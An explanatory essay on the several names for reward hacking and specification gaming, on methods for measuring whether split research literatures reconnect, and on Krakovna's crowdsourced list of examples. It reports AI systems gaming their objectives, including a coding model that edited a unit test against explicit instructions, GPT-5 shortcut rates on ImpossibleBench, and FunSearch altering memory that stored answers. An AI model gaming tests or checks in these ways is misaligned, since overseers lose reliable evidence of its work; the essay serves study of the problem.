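# Surveys, example lists and wiki glossaries as tools for reconnecting split alignment literatures

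## How one AI behaviour came to have several names

Alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. A recurring failure is a system that scores well on what its designers measured but does not do what they wanted. Researchers in more than one field have encountered this failure since at least the 1990s and have given it at least half a dozen names. Those who use one name do not always find work published under another. Lists of examples, forum glossaries, overviews of open problems and broad surveys have all helped reconnect that work.

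### A boat and a test file

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the best-known case in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). They had trained an AI agent, a program that chooses its own actions, to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They wanted it to finish the race quickly and preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points only for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it, but they had assumed that the score would reflect good racing. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each loop to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, it scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

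The other, more recent case comes from *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), which took existing programming tasks and altered their unit tests, the small checks that show whether code gives the right output, so that they contradicted the written description of the task. An agent that follows the description must fail these tests, so any pass means that it took a shortcut. In one run the agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, a language model from Anthropic. The researchers wanted code that met the description, but they scored whether the tests passed. They told the model in capital letters not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. The model reversed the failing test so that it checked for the opposite result, and added a comment about how Python treats classes. The comment was broadly right and the test was faulty, but the model broke its instructions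 by editing the file instead of reporting the fault. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, took shortcuts of one kind or another on 76 percent of one set of impossible tasks drawn from large software projects, but on only 2.9 percent of a set of self-contained puzzles.

The boat learned by reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The reward function is the rule that scores behaviour during this training, and for the boat it was the game's score. A proxy is any measurable stand-in for what people want. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, Rogero (2026) gives the everyday examples of user ratings as a proxy for helpful conversation and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code.

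Rudner and Toner (2021), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief for policymakers, distinguish three easily confused kinds of specification. The ideal specification is what the designer wants, the design specification is the proxy the designer builds in, and the revealed specification is what the system does. For the boat, these are winning the race, points for targets, and circles in a lagoon. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) express the same idea mathematically in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of miniature test environments from DeepMind. They write R for the reward function that the agent observes and R* for a hidden "performance function" that captures what the designer cares about. Any failure is a robustness problem if R and R* are the same, and a specification problem if they differ.

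Training rewarded the boat for the points it was collecting, while nothing rewarded the coding agent during the test. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a post by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, discusses this difference in a footnote but uses the same name for both cases. Others object to the shared name, and the dispute over what it should cover continues. The word "alignment" is also ambiguous. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda that proposes a standard taxonomy for the field, lists both alignment with a particular user and alignment with the values of society as current senses.

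### The names

Clark and Amodei had no special term for what the boat did. They wrote of a misspecified reward function, although Amodei and other co-authors had listed "reward hacking" as a research problem earlier the same year, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Later writers have filed behaviour like the boat's under these names:

- Reward hacking is the term in *Concrete Problems*, and many people who test language models now use it, including METR and the makers of *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for coding agents.
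- Specification gaming is the term of Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, a DeepMind post. They define it as satisfying the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Rudner and Toner use it for their policy readers.
- Reward gaming is what Leike and colleagues called the problem in 2017. A 2022 conference paper, *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, has that phrase in its title and "unhackable" reward functions in its text.
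- Proxy gaming appears in two overviews of risks and open problems, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). The earlier one illustrates it with the story of a bounty on dead cobras in Delhi, which led people to breed cobras.
- Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Academic machine-learning papers often treat reward hacking as an instance of it, according to *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026). Strictly it names a regularity, and reward hacking is one of the things it predicts.

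Zhong and colleagues mostly use a looser term, "cheating", as does NIST, the US standards institute, when it discusses models that subvert their evaluations.

Some of these names came from overlapping groups of researchers. Four of the eight people who wrote about reward gaming in 2017 (Jan Leike, Victoria Krakovna, Tom Everitt and Shane Legg) were among the nine who wrote about specification gaming in 2020, and both groups used the boat as an example. The most likely reason for the change is that the newer phrase covers more. Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of training environment as part of the specification, along with the reward, and they include agents that exploit bugs in a simulator. Each name refers to the part of the set-up that its users were working on, whether the reward, the task description or the measure. Old labels also stay in use. *Reward Hacking in Language Model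 Agents* (2026), for example, reuses the DeepMind environments and labels the miniature boat race "Reward Gaming".

### Four groups of researchers

Some of the names vary by field. Evolutionary computation is the study of programs that improve by mutation and selection. Its counterpart to the reward function is the fitness function, which determines which programs reproduce. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, grouped their cases of this kind under "misspecified fitness functions". One case closely resembles that of the coding agent. Researchers were evolving repairs to faulty programs, and scored each candidate on how little its output differed from target outputs stored in text files. Many candidates began to receive perfect scores, though their code was plainly broken. One program had deleted the target files, and with nothing to compare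 against, the scoring routine gave full marks to it and all its peers. Lehman and colleagues write that most such stories had spread only by word of mouth.

Researchers also discuss the subject on alignment forums, chiefly LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where they post essays and argue in the comments. Much of the vocabulary gets its sharpest criticism there. *Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes exploiting a badly specified training reward from "task gaming", which is cheating on a task set in a prompt. Academic machine learning, where work appears at conferences and as preprints, shares many people and topics with the forums but has its own citation habits.

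AI ethics is further removed from AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 safety and ethics papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same field. This figure covers only co-authorship, so researchers may well read the other field's work more often than it suggests. The two fields also explain failures differently. Safety researchers often blame a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers point to the institutions and historical inequities that a system reproduces.

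A hiring tool at Amazon shows how one case can belong to either literature. The tool learned from the résumés of people the company had already hired, and it marked down résumés that contained words such as "women's". Rudner and Toner treat this as the same general kind of misspecification as the boat, because similarity to past hires was a poor proxy for being a strong candidate. An ethics researcher could agree and still think this explanation omits the most important question, which is why the past hires looked as they did. A list of synonyms would not settle that disagreement, which is about the cause of the failure and the remedy as well as the word.

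### What separate names cost

Keyword searches will miss relevant work that uses different terms. The phrase "reward hacking" appears neither in OpenAI's post about the boat nor in the DeepMind post that defines specification gaming, so searching for it will not lead directly to either. Literature reviews have the same problem on a larger scale. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers, kept only those that matched at least one of 216 keywords they had compiled by hand from existing surveys, and then used a language model to make the final selection. A paper could be excluded at the first step if those surveys had missed its vocabulary. Reviews can also miss work because of where it was published. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a systematic review, covers mainly peer-reviewed papers and recommends that later reviews include more preprints, technical reports and forum posts. A review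 limited to journals and conferences would miss both the OpenAI and the DeepMind posts, whatever keywords it used.

Papers then tend to cite earlier work that uses the same name for the behaviour. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong and colleagues cite *Concrete Problems* for reward hacking and do not cite Krakovna and colleagues. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) cites Krakovna and colleagues for specification gaming, adds that people sometimes call it reward hacking, and does not cite *Concrete Problems*. The separation is far from complete, since the 2026 paper cites *ImpossibleBench* and both papers cite METR's post. Zhong and colleagues also cite a 1998 case from evolutionary computation, in which an evolved aircraft-braking program exploited a number overflow. The two papers therefore differ mostly in where they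 trace the idea to, and much less in which current experiments they cite.

Researchers also duplicate each other's work. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built a test very like Zhong and colleagues' *ImpossibleBench*, and report doing so independently and at the same time. Both teams took programming problems from LiveCodeBench, had Claude Sonnet 4 make a unit test wrong, and counted a pass as an exploit. Both then tried giving the models an alternative to cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let models flag a task for human attention, GPT-5's cheating rate on one set of tasks fell from 54 to 9 percent, while Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offered a "bailout" command and saw large drops for models from OpenAI and xAI, but no change or a slight rise for the rest.

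Differences in vocabulary probably explain little here. The teams were working in the same months, and neither could have found an unpublished paper under any name. Two independent results that broadly agree are also stronger evidence than one. The deleted target files better illustrate the harm that separation can do. A written account of an evolved program that defeated its own tests was available seven years before *ImpossibleBench*, but under a heading that few people working on language models would think to look up.

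### Four jobs for a reconnecting tool

A tool for reconnecting split literatures can do four jobs. One is to gather evidence in a single place, so that readers can find cases without guessing every name for them. Lehman and colleagues did this for evolutionary computation, and Krakovna and colleagues had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming by April 2020.

Another way to reconnect split literatures is to record that two names are synonyms, which can take only a few words. *Confusion around the term reward hacking* quotes LessWrong's explanation of the term, which opens with "Reward hacking, also known as specification gaming". A reader who knew only one of the names can then search for both.

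Settling on a definition is harder, because it means choosing which cases to include. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues count an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly on some evaluation function. Both the boat and the coding agent meet this definition. If the definition instead requires the system to exploit the reward it was trained on, the boat still qualifies, but nobody could classify the coding agent without knowing how Anthropic trained it.

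The last task is to supply a shared citation, a work that people cite for the phenomenon whichever name they use. OpenAI's boat post has come close. Leike and colleagues cite it for reward gaming, while Rudner and Toner and Krakovna and colleagues cite it for specification gaming. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* opens with it. Some of these works list the post's authors as Clark and Amodei and others as Amodei and Clark, which makes citations harder to count automatically.

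A source can do one of these jobs without doing the others. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) introduces reward hacking as "also known as specification gaming", and soon after lists specification gaming as one of six categories of reward hacking. This records the synonym but doesn't make the definition any clearer, because specification gaming can't be both another name for reward hacking and only one of six kinds of it. Papers can also cite the same source but use a term differently. Rogero cites the DeepMind post for early examples of reward hacking, in a survey where the term covers everything from the boat to agents that break into other companies' systems. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite the same post but use "reward hacking" mostly for what happens in training, and "deployment-time specification gaming" for what happens afterwards.

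A paper can also cite several literatures together without explaining how their terms relate. In one paragraph, *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) cites Amodei and colleagues for reward hacking, Krakovna and colleagues for specification gaming, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant for the varieties of Goodhart's law, and Joar Skalse and colleagues for a formal definition. A newcomer who followed those references would reach most of the literature in an afternoon, but would still have to work out which names mean the same thing.

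## How to measure whether two literatures have been reconnected

Measuring how a list, glossary or survey affected a split literature requires measuring several things separately, including shared terminology and citations between the groups. If everyone who writes "specification gaming" switched to "reward hacking" tomorrow but kept citing the same papers, a count of names would show a merger even though the reference lists were as divided as before. Two groups can also keep their own names while reading each other's work closely.

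### Four measures

The simplest measure is the share of papers that use each name for a behaviour. A researcher collects the papers on that behaviour and counts how many use each name, with a separate count for papers that use both. A rising share for one name means the vocabulary is converging, but it isn't evidence about what people read.

A researcher can measure the rate of citation across names, which is the proportion of citations within the collection that join papers using different names for the same topic. Dividing this by the proportion expected if authors ignored names gives a ratio to chance. A ratio of 1 means names make no difference to who cites whom, and 0 means no paper cites one that uses a different name.

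A third measure is the number of works that both literatures cite. A work should count only if at least a set share of the papers on each side, such as one in ten, cite it. Otherwise, a single stray reference on each side would be enough. Two groups can score well on this measure without ever citing each other, because both may cite the same earlier works, such as OpenAI's post about the boat-racing agent.

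Agreement between definitions takes the most work to measure, because someone has to read them. One practical method is to choose a set of cases, such as the boat, the coding agent that reversed a test and the evolved program that deleted its target files. Readers decide which cases each paper's definition covers, then calculate the proportion that two definitions both cover or both exclude. A serious test would need dozens of cases, most of them disputed, since nearly every definition covers the boat.

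### A worked example

In a hypothetical collection of 100 papers on one behaviour, 60 use only name A and 40 use only name B. If authors cited without regard to name, a citation would run from an A paper to a B paper with probability 0.6 × 0.4, and from a B paper to an A paper with the same probability. The expected proportion of citations linking papers that use different names is therefore 2 × 0.6 × 0.4, or 48 percent. In general, if a fraction p of the papers use one name and the rest use the other, this proportion is 2p(1 − p).

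Before a tool appears, 12 percent of citations go from a paper using one name to a paper using the other, and afterwards 36 percent do. The ratio of this share to the share expected by chance rises from 0.25 to 0.75. The papers are still split 60 to 40 between the names, so someone who counted only names would conclude that the tool had no effect.

| Invented situation | Papers using A and B | Expected to cross | Do cross | Ratio to chance |
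|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 60 and 40 | 48% | 12% | 0.25 |
| After the tool | 60 and 40 | 48% | 36% | 0.75 |
| Name A takes over instead | 90 and 10 | 18% | 12% | 0.67 |

The last row shows why the raw rate should be compared with chance. When one name takes over, few papers remain on the other side to cite. The raw rate stays at 12 percent, but that is now two thirds of the rate expected if names had no effect on citations.

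The formula ignores when papers were published. If name A is ten years older than name B, the early A papers had no B papers to cite. Shuffling the names gives a better chance value. The researcher leaves every citation in place, randomly reassigns the names among papers from the same year, counts the crossings, and repeats this about a thousand times.

### Co-authors in safety and ethics

Roytburg and Miller used this kind of shuffling, but without matching by year, in their study of co-authors in AI safety and AI ethics. They dropped anyone with only one paper in the collection, which left 4,564 people. They called someone a safety author if all the keywords their papers matched were safety keywords, an ethics author if all were ethics keywords, and a mixed author otherwise.

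They report 83.1 percent homophily, the share of links that join members of the same group. They call this statistically significant but give no chance value in the text. They also report that 73.5 percent of safety authors' links stay within safety and 68.2 percent of ethics authors' links stay within ethics. The three figures fit together exactly if the homophily calculation leaves out links to mixed authors. With the remaining 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors, about 49 percent of links would cross between fields if field made no difference. About 17 percent did, which is roughly 0.34 times the rate expected by chance.

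The divide is real but describes only part of the network. Of the 4,564 authors, 51 percent are mixed, and they are the most likely to carry ideas between the two fields.

Roytburg and Miller also counted how many co-authorship steps separate two people. Within five steps, 16.9 percent of safety–ethics pairs are connected, against 21.5 percent expected if the labels were random. The gap is smaller here, with a ratio of about 0.79. Their appendix shows that 23.6 percent of safety–safety pairs are connected within five steps, but only 15.0 percent of ethics–ethics pairs, which is slightly lower than the rate for safety–ethics pairs. Ethics authors are thinly connected in general, and this probably explains some of the apparent distance between the fields. At seven steps, the difference between pairs within a field and pairs across fields is no longer statistically significant.

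Roytburg and Miller conclude that exchange between the safety and ethics fields depends on a small number of brokers, but their own controls suggest that the boundary between the fields explains little of this concentration. The 1 percent of authors with the most connections lie on 58.0 percent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics authors. In one control, which kept every link but assigned the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the top 1 percent still lay on 52.9 percent of the paths. The real boundary therefore accounts for about 5 of the 58 percentage points.

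In a second control they kept each author's number of links but randomised whom the links went to, and the figure fell to 38.3 percent. So a large part of the concentration arises because some people have far more co-authors than others. Most of the rest must come from other features of the network, perhaps laboratories and long-standing teams. The 5-point difference is statistically significant, which makes it unlikely to be luck but doesn't make it large. They also treat the fall in the top 1 percent's share to zero, once the 100 best-connected authors are removed, as a sign of fragility, but the share falls to zero in both randomised versions too.

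### Maps of the field

Earlier studies mapped alignment and safety research, and their results are only indirect evidence about its divisions. Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used a map of science that groups papers by how they cite one another, built by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They found 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of papers contained safety keywords, then narrowed these to eight by reading titles and abstracts. The eight clusters contained 15,197 papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning (having a system learn its goals from people).

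Toner and Acharya had included "specification gaming" among their keywords for reward learning, but the clusters they found under that heading were mostly about robots learning from human demonstrations and feedback. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the paper that listed reward hacking as a research problem, was in a separate cluster with books on superintelligence and the singularity. The citations therefore suggested a different grouping for the problem than the overview documents had.

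This is the closest thing to a citation measurement in the early work, but it can't serve as a baseline because a comparison over time needs groups that stay fixed. CSET's map changes as new papers arrive, and after a major update in August 2021 the clusters that Toner and Acharya described no longer existed in their original form. They could only list the closest match for each.

In *Understanding AI alignment research* (2022), Kirchner, Smith and colleagues grouped preprints and Alignment Forum posts by their text. They ran the titles and opening summaries through a language model that turns text into a list of 768 numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. They then sorted the texts into five clusters, which they labelled agent alignment, alignment foundations, tool alignment, AI governance and value alignment. The more theoretical clusters came largely from the forum and the more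 applied ones from preprints, which is consistent with the two venues having different habits.

Papers with similar text may not cite each other, though, so the clusters cannot show who reads whom. Kirchner and colleagues warn that the choice of five clusters was partly subjective, and that papers in one cluster may have quite different methods and aims. Their approach would be more useful as a first step for finding pairs of papers on the same subject under different names. A researcher could then check whether the papers in each pair cite each other.

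*What holds AI safety together?*, a 2026 study by social science PhD students, is much smaller and has more encouraging results. The students gathered 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 authors at 363 institutions, and linked co-authors. More than 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected network. Links between institutions had an assortativity of 0.087. This measure is 1 when institutions work only with their own type, such as universities with universities, and about 0 when type makes no difference.

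Neither figure contradicts the 83.1 percent. The assortativity is by type of institution, while the homophily is by field of research. Belonging to one connected network is a weak condition, since a chain of co-authors of any length is enough. The students also chose papers that practitioners consider canonical. Such papers often have long author lists and well-connected authors, so a sample of them would probably look connected even if the ordinary literature were not. One commenter estimated that adding papers from a few fellowship programmes and non-profits would bring the total to 400 or 500, many of them new to the collection.

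### Co-authorship is not citation

Co-authorship is an imperfect measure of connection, because two people can cite each other for years without writing together, and co-authors may disagree about what their subject is called. Roytburg and Miller acknowledge this limit, but preferred co-authorship because citations are a noisy signal. *What holds AI safety together?* leaves out citations for similar reasons. When a commenter suggested adding them, the students who wrote it replied that they could not find a convincing way to adjust citation counts for a paper's age in such a fast-moving field, and that a citation may express approval or criticism.

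Those are good reasons for people studying collaboration, but they matter less when the question is whether people who use one name know the work published under another. A critical citation still shows that the citing author found the paper, and shuffling names within each year corrects for much of the problem of age.

Large-scale citation analysis is also feasible. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) uses 792,018 works that cite 7,332 papers from ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and compares the amount of citation between topics. As part of its search for simultaneous discoveries, it checks for papers that later work tends to cite together but that do not cite each other. With a few changes, the same check could find papers that are about the same failure but do not cite each other.

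### When the tools define the groups

Most of these studies have a circularity problem. They measure the separation between groups of papers, but they define those groups partly with keywords and categories taken from surveys and overviews, which are among the tools that might reconnect the literature.

Roytburg and Miller tested their survey-derived keywords on 75 safety papers and 75 ethics papers known to be relevant, and the keywords found about 91 percent of the safety papers and 80 percent of the ethics papers. But they had drawn these papers from the same surveys. The test therefore shows only that the keywords find the kind of paper a survey cites, and surveys are most likely to miss work that nobody has connected to the rest of the literature.

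Their labels also make change harder to measure. If a glossary persuaded ethics researchers to start writing about "reward hacking", those researchers would become mixed authors and drop out of the homophily calculation. The 83.1 percent might then stay the same or rise, even though the glossary had succeeded.

A keyword search can also miss one of the names for a behaviour. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, counted papers from 1985 to 2019 in three databases, using categories from a classification that DeepMind had published. They searched for "reward hacking", "wireheading", "reward tampering" and "reward gaming", but not "specification gaming". Toner and Acharya, who drew on the same classification, a 2018 survey and a funder's list of research topics, included "specification gaming" and "wireheading" but not "reward hacking". Each study counted some of the literature on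 the behaviour, but neither could compare "reward hacking" with "specification gaming", its two most common names.

Roytburg and Miller searched for both terms, but grouped them with Goodhart's law as terms for misaligned goals. That was sensible for comparing safety with ethics, but the published results therefore don't distinguish between the two. They have released their code and filtered data, so somebody could separate the terms and add the citations.

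The problem is less severe for CSET's clusters, because keywords only helped to locate them and citations determined which papers they held. A cluster could therefore include many papers that used none of the keywords. Another remedy is for readers to judge the behaviour from descriptions of experiments with every name blanked out, and only afterwards record what each paper called it. This is slow, but it would give the evolved program that deleted its target files a chance of being included.

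### What a before-and-after test would need

Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how any particular list, wiki page, overview or survey affected the names and citations in alignment research. The best evidence on such effects comes from other fields.

McMahan and McFarland (2021), in *Creative Destruction*, studied how being cited in a review article affects a paper's later citations. Their sample held 5.9 million journal articles, and their reviews came from Annual Reviews, which invites experts to summarise their fields. After such a review first cited it, a paper could expect about 11 percent fewer citations in every later year, apparently because people cited the review instead. But around 30 percent of reviewed papers could expect at least a small gain.

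They also examined how often authors cited the reviewed papers together in the seven years before and the seven years after each review. They matched about 6,500 reviews with as many other articles whose references had looked similar beforehand. The reviewed literatures drew closer together than the others, while their tight local clusters loosened and attention moved to a few papers that bridged them. The differences were modest, about a tenth of a standard deviation or less.

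If alignment surveys work the same way, a successful one could push two of the four measures in opposite directions. Authors who used to cite papers under the other name would cite the survey instead, so direct citations across names might fall while shared citations rose. A researcher who tracked only direct citations would conclude that the survey had failed.

Thompson and Hanley (2017) ran an experiment on Wikipedia, reported in *Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia*. They had PhD students write 43 chemistry articles on topics that Wikipedia lacked, uploaded a randomly chosen half in January 2015, and held back the rest. They measured how closely the wording of journal papers resembled each article in the six months before the upload and in a six-month period that began three months after it.

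Scientific language drifts, and similarity fell by about 0.08 percentage points for the articles Thompson and Hanley held back, while it rose by about 0.04 for the ones they uploaded. The difference, 0.12 points, is the estimated effect of being on Wikipedia, which they translate into roughly one word in 830. Without the held-back articles, they would have seen only the 0.04-point rise, a third of the effect. The changes appeared in introductions, results and conclusions, but there was no significant effect on methods sections.

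Papers referenced in the uploaded articles gained about 21 percent more citations than papers referenced in the held-back ones, but the difference was not statistically significant. Another 45 articles, on econometrics, attracted too few readers to be informative. So even a randomised trial on a site as popular as Wikipedia could detect a change in words more easily than a change in citations.

A test in alignment would need a comparison pair to serve the same purpose as the held-back articles. This would be another pair of names for one behaviour, similar to the first in age, number of papers and earlier trend, that the tool did not cover. In the invented example, the ratio for names A and B rose from 0.25 to 0.75. If the ratio for the comparison pair rose from 0.30 to 0.60 over the same years, then 0.30 of the 0.50 rise would probably have happened anyway, and the tool could account for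 at most 0.20.

The researcher would also have to select the papers without using the tool's own vocabulary, include forum posts as well as formal papers, and allow a year or two for new work to appear. Good comparison terms will be hard to find because people tend to write surveys when a subject is already taking off. Several tools may also cover the same names within a few years, which would make their effects hard to separate. Juric and colleagues placed reward hacking among the low-volume topics in safety research up to 2019, so there are few citations to count from before the first tools appeared.

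A wiki could avoid much of this by copying Thompson and Hanley's experiment. Its editors could list synonym pairs that have no entry yet, publish entries for a random half, and wait a year before adding the rest. The entries should be affordable, since the chemistry articles cost 100 dollars each. It would be much harder to find enough pairs with a sizeable literature under each name.

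## Crowdsourced lists of examples

In early 2018, more cases like the boat were scattered across several places. The writer Gwern Branwen kept some on a personal website, and Alex Irpan had included others in a blog post about why reinforcement learning is hard. Catherine Olsson had been collecting them, and Lehman and colleagues had just released their paper on evolutionary computation. In April, Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind merged these into what she called a master list and announced it in a short blog post, *Specification gaming examples in AI*.

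### How the list works

The list is a public spreadsheet. Krakovna took examples from the existing lists, put them into a common format, and shortened or clarified some descriptions. Readers can submit missing cases through a form, but Krakovna decides whether each one fits the definition of specification gaming.

*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of the spreadsheet made between late 2022 and April 2024, has eight columns. One row describes researchers who wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. They rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face, and it learned to flip the block over instead of lifting it. The row gives the researchers' names and their 2017 paper, and separately credits Irpan, whose blog post had passed the example on, so a reader can check the original and see which earlier list it came through.

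Of the 62 examples in the copy, 14 trace to Lehman and colleagues, ten to Branwen, and two each to Olsson and Irpan. Four came anonymously through the form, and most of the rest credit individual researchers or readers. About 25 of the 62 involve some form of artificial evolution, so the list groups evolutionary computation with reinforcement learning under one name. A reader who came for the boat example could also find the repair program that deleted its target files, without knowing the term "misspecified fitness functions".

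Krakovna looked back at the list, probably around the end of 2019, when LessWrong was reviewing its best posts of 2018. She estimated that she had spent about ten hours on it by then, and said the people who compiled the earlier lists had done the hard part.

| When | Examples | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 30 | Krakovna's recollection |
| Around the end of 2019 | 50 | Krakovna's recollection, counting 20 that came through the form |
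| April 2020 | about 60 | Krakovna and colleagues |
| Late 2022 to April 2024 | 62 | Count of the rows in *Specification Gaming Examples* |

Krakovna reported the first two figures and the ten hours herself. They are plausible, but nobody else seems to have checked them. The last figure suggests that growth almost stopped after 2020. The newest experiment in the copy dates from 2021, and only one row concerns a language model. More entries have appeared since, and people dispute whether some of them belong.

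### Hacks and surprises

Krakovna conceded that specification gaming is "a somewhat vague category", but she meant it to cover behaviour that is clearly a hack. She left out solutions that were merely poor or surprising.

This rule is hard to apply to borderline cases. Hackaday's *The Naughty AIs That Gamed The System* (2018), an article for technology hobbyists, described an example from the list in which a model judged skin lesions more likely to be cancerous if the photograph contained a ruler. The later copy has no such row. Krakovna probably removed it, which would make sense because the model had learned an accidental pattern in its data, not exploited a badly stated objective. But the copy still includes neural networks that were supposed to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones and instead relied on the two kinds appearing in alternating order. Perhaps Krakovna kept this example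 because the networks exploited the procedure for presenting the pictures and ignored the pictures themselves.

Other rows fit the rule only loosely, for different reasons. An evolutionary algorithm produced a circuit that needed a logic gate with no connection to the rest of it. This is surprising, but the circuit worked. In the one row about a language model, programmers accidentally flipped the sign of the reward and the model learned to write obscene text. The model did maximise the reward it had, but the loophole was a coding mistake. Most of the 62 rows fit the rule much more clearly.

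In a comment on Krakovna's blog, preserved in Longterm Wiki's *specification gaming examples database*, one reader objected that "gaming" and "hack" suggest a system that knows what the user wants and decides to violate it. The objection is fair for the boat, which had no information about the purpose of a race beyond its score, but weaker for the coding agent that edited a test after reading an instruction not to.

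The list is good evidence that these failures happen in many kinds of system, but it can't show how often, because it leaves out experiments in which nothing went wrong. Its rows also cover different amounts. Four different exploits from one hide-and-seek experiment share a row, while faults in learned reward models for four Atari games take up a row each. The sources range from journal papers to a tweet about a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumpers. It learned to drive backwards because it had no bumpers at the back.

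### Why people used it

Krakovna was surprised by how widely people adopted the list. She thought it helped that the list was fun, comprehensive and up to date, had a standard format, and took contributions, which gave people some sense of ownership. She saw many people post their favourite examples on Twitter, and once reported that a burst of attention had brought in new submissions.

Hackaday clearly chose its examples to amuse. In one, creatures that researchers were evolving to move fast grew very tall and fell over. One reader gave a more practical reason for using the list. Before it existed, the reader had to think of examples during a conversation and couldn't be sure that any of them had really happened. With the list, the reader could point to a case and its source.

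Krakovna also found the list useful in argument. People who see a single example often reply that the designer should just close that loophole, and she thought this reply was much less convincing after fifty examples. The number alone doesn't quite refute the reply, because each of the fifty designers might have needed only one fix. A single system that keeps finding new loopholes would be stronger evidence against it.

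The hide-and-seek experiment is such a case. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection that Krakovna co-wrote, describes what happened after each repair. The hiders first learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it forever, because the playing area had no boundary. The researchers added walls around the area and a penalty for leaving it. Later the hiders learned to push ramps through those walls at just the right angle, so that the seekers couldn't use them. The seekers learned to stand on boxes and "surf" them over the hiders' defences.

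The list's effect on researchers' vocabulary is much harder to determine. Rudner and Toner use "specification gaming" as a heading in their policy brief, but by then DeepMind had published its own post on the subject. The list and the post shared a lead author, the term itself and many examples, so their effects would be difficult to separate.

### One example, several explanations

People who disagree about theory can still use the same example, because accepting that something happened doesn't commit them to an explanation of it. In their 2020 post, Krakovna and colleagues point out that someone developing learning algorithms could see the flipped Lego block as good news, since the algorithm found a clever way to collect the reward, while someone who wants the blocks stacked will see a failure and blame the reward.

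Krakovna told participants at an online AI safety event that she and her colleagues had wanted the post's framing to make sense to reinforcement learning researchers as well as safety researchers. She also said that they had received little feedback, so it is unclear how well this worked. One participant liked the attempt and called reaching the wider reinforcement learning community an open problem.

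Krakovna and colleagues also compare the Lego arm with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. AlphaGo's Move 37 surprised experts and turned out to be excellent. They place the flipped block and Move 37 on one spectrum of unexpected solutions, and admit that they can't objectively distinguish between the two kinds. This is a problem for the rule that an entry must be a hack, because someone has to judge what the designer would have wanted. That judgment is easy for most rows, but the spreadsheet contains no test for making it.

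The spreadsheet also has no column for causes. The 2020 post suggests several, and one of them, shaping rewards, shows why it is useful to have old and new cases together. Designers often add these small rewards for progress towards a goal, but they can change which behaviour earns the most. One safe method is to give every situation s a rating Φ(s), and to give the agent a reward of Φ(s′) − Φ(s) when it moves from s to s′. Ignoring any discounting of later rewards, an agent that travels in a circle ends with the rating it started with, so its shaping rewards for the loop add up to zero.

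The boat could earn reward from the same targets on every lap. Two much older entries describe reward functions with the same fault. In 1998, researchers rewarded a simulated bicycle for moving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for moving away, and it learned to ride in circles. A soccer robot in a 1999 paper was rewarded for touching the ball, and it learned to stand next to the ball and vibrate. The spreadsheet lists all three alphabetically and doesn't link them, but a reader who knows about reward shaping can pick them out quickly.

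### Gaming and tampering

Krakovna used the examples in her research to distinguish reward gaming from reward tampering. In her review of the list, she defined reward gaming as the result of a badly designed reward function, as with the boat. Reward tampering happens when designers implement the reward function incorrectly, or when it is part of the environment and the agent can affect it. Her example was an agent that found a bug in the arcade game Q*bert that made the platforms blink and gave the agent a huge number of points.

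In April 2020, Krakovna and colleagues moved the boundary by treating the exploitation of simulator bugs as its own class of specification gaming. Their example was a simulated robot that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They used "reward tampering" for agents that manipulate the objective itself, whether that is a reward function stored on a computer or a person's preferences. By these definitions, the Q*bert agent seems closer to the sliding robot than to a case of tampering. Its row in the spreadsheet didn't need to change, because the spreadsheet had never put it in a category.

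Krakovna also wrote in her review that there were no real examples yet of an agent gaining control of the reward channel, the route by which the reward reaches the agent. The repair program that deleted its target files comes close, because the scoring routine compared its output with those files. Dharna and colleagues report a more recent case from FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to evolve programs. It found where the correct answer was stored in the computer's memory and altered that memory to make the answer easier to match. Neither system could set its score to whatever it liked, so Krakovna's claim may still hold on a strict reading, but both came much closer to controlling the reward channel than a boat going round in circles does.

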